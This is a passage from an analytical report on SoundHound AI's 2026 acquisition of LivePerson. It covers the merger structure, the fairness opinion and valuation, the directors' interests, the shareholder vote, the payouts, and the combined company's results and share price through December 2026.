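On June 2 the lawyers discussed paying the Tel Aviv holders in cash instead of stock, which would remove the need for a prospectus. SoundHound was open to this but worried about the cost. It had agreed to an all-stock deal, and the amount of cash would depend on its share price and the number of Tel Aviv shares. Paying cash could also give LivePerson's shareholders appraisal rights.

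A shareholder with appraisal rights can refuse the merger price and ask a court to decide what the shares are worth, which the company then pays in cash. Under the law of Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, holders of a listed stock generally have no such right if the merger pays them in another listed stock. A single merger that paid some holders in cash might have given the right to all of them, and SoundHound could not estimate what a court would award.

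### Two mergers and a cap on the cash

LivePerson's lawyers proposed two mergers instead of one, and the companies signed a revised agreement on July 2. SoundHound would first merge a new subsidiary into LivePerson, turning the shares held outside Tel Aviv into SoundHound stock. At least a minute later, it would merge another new subsidiary into LivePerson, turning the Tel Aviv shares into cash. Only the Tel Aviv holders had appraisal rights, because only they had to accept cash for their shares.

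The cash for each Tel Aviv share would equal the market value of the SoundHound stock that other holders received for theirs, but SoundHound would pay no more than $7.5 million in total. It based this cap on the Tel Aviv holders' stake, which was about 17.5 percent of LivePerson's shares, including those owed to employees. The table assumes 2.25 million Tel Aviv shares and uses the $7 to $12 price collar agreed in April:

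| SoundHound's average price | Value of stock for one share held outside Tel Aviv | Cash for one Tel Aviv share |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $2.38 | $2.38 |
| $9 | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| $14 | $3.89 | $3.33 |

The Tel Aviv holders would lose as much as everyone else if SoundHound's stock fell below $7, but the cap would keep them from gaining if it rose above $12. The agreement also barred other shareholders from moving their stock to Tel Aviv to get cash. If the number of Tel Aviv shares had grown to 3 million, the cap would have cut the payment to $2.50 per share.

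To use their appraisal rights, Tel Aviv holders had to send LivePerson a written demand before the vote, refrain from voting for the merger, keep their shares in Tel Aviv until closing, and make sure someone petitioned the Delaware Court of Chancery within 120 days afterward. For a closing on September 4, that period runs to January 2, 2027. Going to court was risky because a judge can set a value below the merger price, and the valuation LivePerson's board had received in April suggested that the shares were worth almost nothing.

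### Who would call the price fair

A board that sells a company usually asks an investment bank for a fairness opinion, a letter stating whether the price is financially fair to shareholders. Lazard, which had run the search for a buyer, was the obvious choice. But in late March it told LivePerson's directors that it does not give such opinions when secured lenders are not repaid in full. It added that this did not mean it opposed the deal.

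LivePerson did not explain why Lazard has this practice. One possible reason is that shareholders in such a deal are paid out of money the lenders could have claimed. The price shareholders receive then depends on how hard each side bargains, and it is difficult for a bank to certify that price as fair.

The board hired Houlihan Lokey instead and signed the engagement letter on April 15, six days before the deal. Houlihan Lokey already knew LivePerson's debts because it had advised the holders of the 2026 convertible notes in the 2025 exchange, for a fee of about $3 million. The exchange gave those holders the second lien notes that SoundHound now had to buy out. The directors decided there was no conflict because the bank no longer worked for the noteholders.

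The lenders, Houlihan Lokey's former clients, still had a stake in its opinion. Money paid to shareholders might otherwise have gone to the lenders, but they also needed shareholders to approve the merger, and a favorable opinion would help. The bank's fee gave it less reason to favor the deal, because none of the $1.5 million LivePerson owed it depended on the closing. Most of the fee was due when the bank delivered its opinion.

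### How Houlihan Lokey valued the business

Houlihan Lokey valued LivePerson in two ways. It compared LivePerson with eight listed companies and applied a range of price-to-revenue ratios to LivePerson's expected sales. It also ran a discounted cash flow analysis, which adds up the cash a business is expected to produce in future years, giving less weight to cash that arrives later.

| Method | Main assumptions | Value of the business |
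|---|---|---|
| Listed companies, 2026 revenue | 0.75 to 1.25 times revenue | $152.8–254.6 million |
| Listed companies, 2027 revenue | 0.75 to 1.25 times revenue | $137.6–229.3 million |
| Discounted cash flow | Business worth 1.25 to 1.75 times revenue at the end of 2029; discount rate of 14 to 15 percent a year | $120.5–188.1 million |

LivePerson's managers told the investment bank Houlihan Lokey that the company had $367.8 million in debt and $101.5 million in cash, which left net debt of $266.3 million. The highest estimate of the business's value was $12 million less than that. Houlihan Lokey called the implied value of the shares "de minimis", or negligible. On April 21 it told the board that the price was fair, as almost any price would have been if the shares were worth nothing.

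The cash flow analysis relied on these forecasts by LivePerson's managers:

| $ million | April–December 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 149.5 | 183.4 | 189.4 | 205.1 |
| Profit before interest, taxes, depreciation and stock pay | 3.6 | 2.3 | 11.2 | 23.6 |
| Cash flow before interest, counting stock pay as a cost | −15.4 | −18.9 | −6.5 | 6.3 |

The cash flows total negative $34.5 million, or about positive $11 million if employees' stock pay isn't counted as a cost. Nearly all of the estimated value therefore came from what the business might be worth at the end of 2029.

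Management's forecasts were hopeful, even though managers who want a sale approved have a reason to make the company's future look bleak. They had revenue growing 3 percent in 2028 and 8 percent in 2029, after it had fallen 22 percent a year for three years. That makes the bank's conclusion more convincing, since it found the shares worthless even if the turnaround worked.

Houlihan Lokey's choice of ratios is easier to dispute, because its range stopped at 1.25 times expected 2026 revenue and the most highly valued of the eight companies was worth 1.95 times. But the business had to be worth at least $309 million, or about 1.5 times revenue, for LivePerson's shares to be worth more than $42.8 million after its debts. The average for the group was 1.23, and LivePerson was losing customers quickly.

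LivePerson's stock still traded at $3.33 a share the day before the announcement. Stock in a company with too much debt can keep some value as long as the business might recover or its lenders might accept less than they are owed. Shareholders who voted no would have been betting on one of those outcomes.

Houlihan Lokey's opinion covered only the price paid to shareholders. The board did not ask the bank whether the split between shareholders and lenders was fair, or whether LivePerson had better alternatives. The bank had no access to SoundHound's managers or their forecasts, so it treated SoundHound's recent stock price as a reasonable measure of the stock's value. The bank did not update its opinion when the companies changed the agreement in July.

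### The board's recommendation and its members' interests

LivePerson's directors unanimously recommended the deal in April and again in July. They argued mainly that shareholders would get nothing without the secured noteholders' discount. They also said shareholders could sell their SoundHound stock immediately or keep it and share in any gains. The drawbacks they listed included the risk of a cash shortfall and the lack of appraisal rights for most holders.

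Some of the people recommending the deal had other financial interests in it. LivePerson's chief executive, John Sabino, could receive about $1.8 million, its finance chief, John Collins, $954,000, and its technology chief, Christopher Mina, $632,000 if they lost their jobs in connection with the sale. These estimates cover severance, stock awards and health insurance. Only Mina's $250,000 bonus depended on the closing alone. Sabino's existing shares were worth less than $140,000 at the deal price, so a slightly higher price would have gained him far less than his possible severance.

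Ryan Vardeman, a LivePerson director, was also linked to one of its lenders through his investment fund, Palogic. The fund held about $3.9 million of the 2026 convertible notes, almost a fifth of those remaining, and $3.3 million of second lien notes. Under the deal, Palogic would receive roughly $3.9 million in cash and $2.3 million in SoundHound stock for its notes, but less than $150,000 for its 44,422 LivePerson shares. It therefore had much more to gain from a deal that paid the lenders than from a higher share price. LivePerson disclosed these holdings, and the board said it had considered its members' interests.

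The proxy statement also warned that shareholders might sue to stop the mergers or seek damages, but it named no lawsuit.

### Why the vote took two meetings

Only people who owned LivePerson shares on July 6 could vote. Approval required a majority of all 12,332,427 shares that existed on that date, or 6,166,214 votes, regardless of turnout.

This requirement was hard to meet for a company without a dominant shareholder. The investment firm Davidson Kempner was the only holder LivePerson knew of with more than 5 percent, and the directors and executives together had about 2 percent. Investors who held shares through a broker had to send voting instructions. Anyone who sold after July 6 generally kept the vote but had little reason to use it.

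Voting was harder still for the Tel Aviv holders. According to Quartr's *LivePerson (LPSN) Proxy filing summary* (2026), they had to either get a certificate of ownership and deliver it with a proxy card to lawyers in Israel, or use the Israeli regulator's electronic voting system. They owned about 18 percent of the outstanding shares, so if none of them had voted, the merger would have needed votes in favor from 61 percent of the other shares.

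LivePerson spent August asking shareholders for their votes. In a letter to shareholders, LivePerson (2026) stressed that an unused vote would count against the deal. LivePerson (2026) also announced an online meeting for investors on August 5, quoting Sabino's appeal that "every single vote matters". At the meeting, the company warned that rejecting the deal might leave shareholders with nothing, according to Quartr's *LivePerson (LPSN) Status update summary* (2026). On August 18, LivePerson (2026) gave shareholders until the following night to vote.

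LivePerson's shares meanwhile traded well below the $3.33 promised in the deal. Their closing price averaged $2.71 over the first five trading days after the announcement. According to Google Finance, they closed at $1.79 on August 3, 46 percent below $3.33, and had recovered to $2.82 by August 13. Weakness in SoundHound's stock could have explained the entire August 3 gap only if that stock had been trading at about $3.76, but it averaged $7.08 in the second half of August. Investors probably doubted that the deal would close or feared that a cash shortfall would reduce their payment.

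LivePerson's second-quarter results gave shareholders another reason to accept the deal. Quartr reported that revenue fell 12 percent from a year earlier and that the company wrote down the value of past acquisitions by $51.8 million. The write-down used no cash, but the fall in revenue suggested that waiting for a recovery would be risky.

When the meeting opened on August 20, about 97 percent of the votes cast were in favor, but they fell short of the 6,166,214 needed. This means that at most about 6.36 million shares, or 52 percent of the total, had been voted either way. LivePerson had also asked shareholders to let it adjourn the meeting if this happened, which required only a majority of the shares represented there. They agreed, giving the company until September 2 to collect more votes.

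On September 2, shareholders approved the merger with 6,339,066 votes, or 51.4 percent of all shares. That was 172,852 more votes than required, representing shares worth less than $600,000 at the deal price. Shareholders asked no questions at the meeting and also approved the executives' payments in a nonbinding vote.

Few shareholders voted against the deal. The margin was thin mostly because of unvoted shares. Some of their owners may have disliked the price but not bothered to vote, while others may never have opened the mailing or may already have sold.

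### What each group received

LivePerson expected to close the deal two days after the vote, according to Pulse 2.0's *LivePerson Stockholders Approve Acquisition By SoundHound AI* (2026). It did so on September 4, a few days before its planned delisting in Tel Aviv. SoundHound AI (2026) announced the closing and named Collins finance chief of the combined company. SoundHound gave the final payments in a Form 8-K filed the same day:

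| Group | Payment | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lynrock (first lien notes) | 25.14 million SoundHound shares | $178.0 million |
| Second lien noteholders | 11.75 million SoundHound shares | $83.2 million |
| LivePerson shareholders outside Tel Aviv | 0.4673 SoundHound shares for each LivePerson share | $3.31 a share |
| LivePerson shareholders in Tel Aviv | Cash | $3.31 a share |

LivePerson shareholders received either stock or cash for each share. The noteholders also received the small cash payments due under their agreement.

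These figures imply a SoundHound share price of about $7.08, which was the average over the ten trading days from August 19 to September 1. Dividing $3.31 by 0.4673 gives this price, as does dividing Lynrock's $178.0 million payment by 25.14 million shares.

SoundHound's average stock price was about 15 percent below its April 20 close of $8.32 but 1 percent above the $7 floor, so LivePerson's investors received the full dollar value they had been promised. The lower price diluted SoundHound's existing shareholders further, because the company had to issue about 18 percent more shares than it would have at $8.32.

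An investor with 100 LivePerson shares was owed 46.73 SoundHound shares, worth about $331 at the average price. She received 46 shares and cash for the fraction. If she had bought her LivePerson stock at $1.79 on August 3, she would have gained about 85 percent in a month.

The payment was two cents below the $3.33 announced in April. An increase in the number of LivePerson shares, from about 12.85 million to 12.93 million including those owed to employees, would explain the difference. A $1 million cash shortfall would have cut the payment by about 8 cents a share, so LivePerson must have met its cash target or come very close. The $7.5 million cap did not reduce the Tel Aviv payment, since those holders received the same value as everyone else.

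SoundHound issued roughly 42 million shares at closing, not counting those it will owe to LivePerson employees. The exact number depends on how many LivePerson shares were held in Tel Aviv. The new shares added almost 10 percent to SoundHound's early July share count. Lynrock ended up with about 5 percent of SoundHound's shares, and LivePerson's former shareholders received about 1 percent.

If SoundHound missed its deadlines for filing the documents that let the noteholders resell their shares, it would owe them 1 percent of the value of their stock for every 30 days of delay, up to 3 percent.

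## The combined company from September to December 2026

SoundHound gave LivePerson's finance chief, John Collins, the same job at the combined company. He replaced James Hom, a SoundHound co-founder who had been filling in since April. According to SoundHound AI (2026), the previous finance chief, Nitesh Sharan, left on April 3 for a quantum computing company, less than three weeks before SoundHound signed the deal.

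Collins knew LivePerson's contracts and costs, which made him useful for merging the two businesses. When SoundHound AI announced his appointment, it credited him with debt restructurings that captured $227 million in discounts and shifted value from lenders to shareholders. The sum appears to combine $46 million from the 2024 exchange with Lynrock and the $181 million LivePerson claimed for the 2025 exchange, a figure that excluded the stock it gave the noteholders. LivePerson's shareholders kept little of the benefit, as their shares fell from $14.40 in July 2025 to $3.31 at the sale.

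The announcement quoted John Sabino as LivePerson's chief executive but named no role for him at SoundHound.

### Products and customers

SoundHound planned to merge LivePerson's software into OASYS, its system for building AI agents. On closing day, it announced that customers "can now deploy a single conversational AI platform" for voice, chat and social messaging, but also that it would release combined products in "the coming quarters". The later timing is more believable because the technical work had just begun.

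SoundHound was still moving its own customers to OASYS. In late August, 30 to 45 percent were testing it or switching to it, according to Constellation Research's *SoundHound AI* (2026), and the company wanted 80 to 90 percent on it by year-end. The first figure includes customers who were only testing OASYS, so fewer had finished the move. LivePerson's customers added to this work.

Prior (2026) reported in the Foreign Policy Journal article *SoundHound AI (NASDAQ: SOUN) Narrows Operating Losses Sharply* that SoundHound moved hundreds of existing customers to its own AI models during the third quarter. This reduces what SoundHound pays for other companies' models.

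*SoundHound AI (NASDAQ: SOUN) Burns Cash Faster* (Prior, 2026) reports that new customers that quarter included a US healthcare benefits provider, a European telecom operator and a British water utility. SoundHound also agreed to put its voice software in about 20 million LG televisions in the United States. These contracts are poor evidence that the merger helped, because Prior does not link any of them to LivePerson's customers.

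LivePerson's 90 largest accounts together paid more than $100 million a year, according to Prior's article of November 25. In his earlier article, he called roughly the same amount "opportunities", which would mean possible future sales. The later description fits LivePerson's size better, because it implies at least $1.1 million per account, compared with an average of $680,000 for all large and mid-sized customers in 2025. If it is right, SoundHound could meet its 2027 minimum of $100 million from LivePerson's customers by keeping these 90 accounts at their current spending.

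SoundHound was in contact with almost all of LivePerson's largest customers by November, but that doesn't show how many renewed their contracts or bought voice AI.

### Results for the second and third quarters

The second quarter was SoundHound's last full quarter without LivePerson, and it was a strong one. SoundHound AI (2026) reported revenue of $61.9 million, up 45 percent from a year earlier, and Hom attributed the growth to large contracts for OASYS. The third quarter included LivePerson from September 4:

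| $ million, except gross margin | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 44.2 | 61.9 | 62.4 |
| Gross margin | 31.1% | 45.1% | 34.1% |
| Net loss | 25.0 | 42.8 | 46.4 |
| Gain from revaluing shares promised to sellers | 39.4 | 3.7 | 23.4 |
| Net loss without that gain | 64.4 | 46.5 | 69.8 |
| Cash used in running the business | 26.3 | 33.7 | 36.0 |
| Cash at the end of the quarter | 216 | 203 | 208 |

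Third-quarter revenue was 48.5 percent higher than a year earlier but 5 percent below the $65.8 million analysts expected, according to FinancialContent's *SoundHound AI (NASDAQ:SOUN) misses Q3 2026 sales expectations, stock drops* (2026). Revenue was slightly higher than in the second quarter, but gross profit fell from $27.9 million to about $21.3 million. Prior attributed part of the weaker margin to contracts SoundHound had taken over in acquisitions and was ending.

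Prior considered the smaller operating loss more important than the missed revenue estimate. The loss was about $46.5 million, or 74.5 percent of revenue, compared with 276 percent a year earlier. But it included a $23.4 million gain from revaluing shares that SoundHound had promised to the sellers of companies it acquired earlier. Without that gain, the operating loss would have been about $70 million, more than the quarter's revenue.

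A year earlier, the revaluation increased SoundHound's operating loss, which was $116 million. It accounted for roughly $70 million of that loss if stock pay, depreciation and acquisition costs were about the same as in the previous quarter. By this estimate, the underlying operating loss was about $47 million and grew by half over the following year. Some of the increase probably came from one-time costs of buying LivePerson.

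SoundHound's preferred measure, adjusted EBITDA, excludes the revaluation, stock pay and several other costs. The loss on that measure also grew, to $20.7 million from $14.5 million a year earlier and $9.6 million in the second quarter.

### How much revenue came from LivePerson

LivePerson added nearly a month of revenue to the third quarter. Rough estimates of the amount range from a low based on the $100 million a year from its 90 largest accounts to a high based on the $149.5 million its managers had projected for April through December.

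| $ million | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LivePerson's revenue, September 4–30 | 7 | 15 |
| Rest of SoundHound's third-quarter revenue | 55 | 48 |
| Change from the second quarter | −11% | −23% |
| Change from a year earlier | +31% | +14% |

SoundHound's older business therefore almost certainly shrank between the second and third quarters. It would have stayed level only if LivePerson had brought in just about $500,000 in 27 days. The older business was still larger than a year earlier, when SoundHound AI (2025) reported $42 million in revenue. Part of that growth came from Interactions, which SoundHound bought in September 2025.

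### The move away from one-time licenses

Keyvan Mohajer, SoundHound's chief executive, said the company had missed the revenue estimate partly by choice. It had signed fewer one-time software licenses and more contracts for hosted software, which SoundHound runs for the customer.

Whether a customer runs the software itself or has SoundHound host it affects when SoundHound records the revenue. Suppose a customer agrees to pay $3.6 million over three years. If the customer buys a license to run the software itself, SoundHound may record most of the total as soon as it delivers the software. If SoundHound hosts the software, it records $300,000 each quarter. A company that switches to hosting therefore reports less revenue at first, even if it sells just as much and customers pay on the same schedule.

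Mohajer said one-time licenses had fallen to about 10 percent of third-quarter revenue, or roughly $6 million. His explanation is plausible, because another $3.4 million in licenses would have brought revenue up to analysts' estimate and raised the licenses' share to only 15 percent. It would also help explain the second quarter, when large new contracts quickly raised both revenue and gross margin. Licenses recorded up front increase revenue immediately, and they raise gross margin because they cost little to deliver.

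However, slower sales would also have reduced revenue, and SoundHound's billings, the amount it charged customers, rose only 9.8 percent from a year earlier, to $44.7 million. FinancialContent noted that SoundHound was recording revenue faster than it was collecting cash, which could signal slower growth ahead. One-time licenses can cause such a gap, but $6 million of them cannot explain all of the $18 million by which revenue exceeded billings. LivePerson may explain some of the rest, because many of its customers had paid for September before SoundHound owned the company.

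If the shift is the main cause, the hosted contracts SoundHound signed in 2026 should add to its revenue in 2027. The company expects the shift to keep reducing reported revenue until then.

### The new forecasts

In August SoundHound raised the bottom of its 2026 revenue forecast from $225 million to $230 million and left the top at $260 million. That forecast excluded LivePerson, and the company said it would update the range once the deal closed. In November it forecast $250 million to $260 million.

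The new range looks better than the old one because its bottom is $20 million higher. But it presumably includes almost four months of LivePerson, and the same two estimates of LivePerson's revenue show how much less SoundHound now expected from its older business:

| 2026 revenue, $ million | Low LivePerson estimate | High LivePerson estimate |
|---|---|---|
| November forecast | 250–260 | 250–260 |
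| LivePerson, September 4–December 31 | 33 | 65 |
| SoundHound's older business | 217–227 | 185–195 |
| August forecast for the older business | 230–260 | 230–260 |

On either estimate, the November forecast for the older business was below the bottom of the August range. The middle of the range fell by 9 to 22 percent. The move to hosted software accounts for some of the drop, but SoundHound had already begun selling OASYS when it made the August forecast.

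SoundHound kept its 2027 revenue forecast of $350 million to $400 million. The increase from 2026 comes largely from owning LivePerson for a full year. To meet its 2026 forecast, the company needs $82 million to $92 million in the fourth quarter. Four quarters at that level would bring in $326 million to $366 million, so SoundHound could reach the 2027 range with modest growth if it stopped LivePerson's decline.

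Collins also forecast for the first time that adjusted EBITDA would turn positive in the second half of 2027 and stay positive. According to Prior, SoundHound's executives said they could achieve this even at the bottom of the revenue range.

### Cost cuts and cash

SoundHound promised to cut its annual costs by at least $120 million by removing duplicate operations, merging overlapping systems and spending less on cloud computing. Removing duplicate operations usually means cutting jobs, but Prior gives the savings only in dollars. His first article reported that SoundHound had already made more than $80 million of the cuts, and his later article said it had committed to finishing them before January 1. The third-quarter results therefore probably include little of the savings.

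The savings target is large compared with LivePerson, whose managers had projected about $130 million of spending on sales, development and administration in 2027, so SoundHound will almost certainly have to cut its own costs as well. Prior (2026) reported in *SoundHound AI (NASDAQ: SOUN) Cuts $15 Million In Costs* that SoundHound had found $15 million of savings by using its own AI agents internally. If these savings count toward the target, they make up an eighth of it.

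By a rough calculation, the cuts alone might not make the combined company profitable. SoundHound's third-quarter adjusted EBITDA loss was equivalent to $83 million a year. LivePerson's managers expected the company to roughly break even by a similar measure in 2027, on revenue of $183 million. Savings of $120 million would then turn the combined loss into a $37 million profit. But if LivePerson brought in only the $100 million in SoundHound's forecast, the missing revenue would reduce profit by about $60 million at LivePerson's projected margin. The combined company would then lose about $23 million a year unless its older business grew or it cut more.

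SoundHound could also report positive adjusted EBITDA and still use cash, because the measure excludes severance and other acquisition costs that the company has to pay. Its operations used $36.0 million in cash in the third quarter. FinancialContent put the outflow at $44.0 million including spending on equipment and software, up from $34.1 million in the second quarter.

SoundHound's cash nevertheless rose from $203 million in June to $207.6 million, which LivePerson's own cash can explain. The merger terms required LivePerson to have about $54 million left after repaying its convertible notes, and SoundHound paid roughly $7 million to the Tel Aviv holders. Adding the $54 million to the June balance, then subtracting the $7 million and the $44 million outflow, gives about $206 million.

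SoundHound cannot repeat that boost. At the third quarter's rate of spending, its cash would last 14 to 17 months, until between late 2027 and early 2028. That leaves little room for delay in reaching its profit target. It could borrow, since it has no debt, or sell more stock, as it often has. In the first half of 2026 it raised $46.7 million from financing, without which its cash would have fallen by about $92 million.

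### LivePerson in SoundHound's accounts

Accounting rules require a buyer to divide the purchase price among the assets it acquired, such as software and customer relationships, and to record the remainder as goodwill. SoundHound must value the stock it paid with at the market price on closing day, so the later fall in its share price does not lower the recorded cost of LivePerson.

After an acquisition, the buyer charges the cost of the acquired software and customer relationships against its profits over several years. Charges for software that the company sells reduce its gross margin. In the second quarter, charges from earlier acquisitions took 9 percentage points off SoundHound's gross margin, and LivePerson's software adds to these charges. Part of the fall in gross margin since then may therefore come from accounting for the purchase rather than from higher running costs.

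Goodwill stays on the books until the buyer decides that the business is worth less than it recorded. A long fall in the buyer's share price can force the buyer to check whether that has happened.

The $23.4 million gain in the third quarter came from SoundHound's earlier acquisitions, not from LivePerson, whose owners and lenders received payment at closing.

### Why SoundHound's stock fell

SoundHound's stock lost 42 percent between the closing of the deal, when the average used to calculate the payment was about $7.08, and the day after its third-quarter results:

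| Date | Share price | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Average before the September 4 closing | $7.08 | |
| September 16 | $7.04 | −$0.04 |
| September 17, opening | $6.00 | −$1.04 |
| October 9 | $5.39 | −$0.61 |
| November 5, before the results | $4.26 | −$1.13 |
| November 6, afternoon | $4.08 | −$0.18 |

The September prices come from Earnings Feed's *SOUNDHOUND AI, INC*, a page that tracks the company's filings, and the October price comes from Scott (2026), *SoundHound AI (NASDAQ: SOUN) Slides 46% In 2026*. The results account for only 18 cents of the $3.00 fall, although the stock briefly dropped further, to $3.94.

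The largest one-day drop in the table came on September 17, when the stock opened 15 percent lower. A fall like that usually follows overnight news, but the cause of this one is unclear. Dilution alone is a weak explanation, because the acquisition had closed as expected almost two weeks earlier, and investors had known since April that SoundHound would issue between 25 million and 43 million shares.

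The wider market explains part of the decline in October and early November. In mid-October the stock fell 4.5 percent after US inflation came in higher than economists expected and bond yields rose, according to FinancialContent's *Why SoundHound AI (SOUN) stock is down today* (2026). Higher yields hurt companies like SoundHound most because investors put a lower value on profits that are years away. On November 5, hours before SoundHound's report, Nvidia fell 9 percent and the chipmakers AMD and Micron each fell 17 percent. Software stocks fell less, with Microsoft down 4 percent.

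On November 6, Nvidia recovered by 3 percent and AMD by 11 percent, while SoundHound fell another 4 percent, so SoundHound's fall that day was a response to its results. The fall was small for a stock that had moved by more than 5 percent on 48 days in the past year.

Buying LivePerson may have hurt the stock indirectly by lowering margins and making the forecasts harder to interpret. SoundHound's heavy use of cash was a concern regardless of the deal. These prices do not separate the two effects, so the most direct evidence of what investors thought of the deal is the stock's 5.6 percent fall on the day of the announcement.

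The stock kept falling after the results. On December 6, Prior (2026) wrote in *SoundHound AI (NASDAQ: SOUN) Bets $120M In Cost Cuts* that it had lost 67 percent in total. If he measured from the end of 2025, when the shares stood at $9.97, the price had fallen to about $3.30.

SoundHound usually buys companies with new stock, and its lower share price means it must issue more shares for a purchase of the same size. After the results, its market value was about $1.9 billion, so a $100 million purchase would increase the number of shares by about 5 percent. In mid-2025, the same purchase would have added little more than 2 percent.

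### What the payment was worth by November

Noteholders and shareholders who kept their SoundHound stock lost the same proportion of its value. The Tel Aviv holders, who had received cash, lost nothing:

| Group | Value at closing | Value at $4.08 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Lynrock (first lien notes) | $178.0 million | $102.6 million |
| Second lien noteholders | $83.2 million | $47.9 million |
| Holder of 100 LivePerson shares outside Tel Aviv | $331 | $191 |
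| Holder of 100 LivePerson shares in Tel Aviv | $331 | $331 |

At $4.08 a share, the stock Lynrock received was worth 46 cents for each dollar of notes it had held in April, and the second lien noteholders' stock was worth 40 cents. The whole payment would have given LivePerson an enterprise value of about $125 million, half the announced figure. That is less than the $150 million to $200 million that other possible buyers had mentioned as their limit, though none had made an offer.

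SoundHound's existing shareholders had given up about 9 percent of the combined company to acquire LivePerson. The fall in the stock price did not change that share, so it did not make LivePerson cheaper for them.

LivePerson's investors could have avoided most of the loss by selling early, since the stock still closed at $7.04 on September 16. If the acquisition had been delayed until October, the price would have been below the $7 floor, and they would have received almost the same number of shares, worth much less.

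It is unclear whether the noteholders sold. Earnings Feed lists five Form 144 notices for SoundHound stock between September 15 and 17. Company insiders and holders of restricted shares file these forms when they plan to sell. Four arrived within 21 minutes on the evening of September 15, which looks more like several executives selling after receiving stock awards than investment funds selling a large block. The noteholders could also have protected themselves before the closing by selling borrowed stock, which their agreement allowed.
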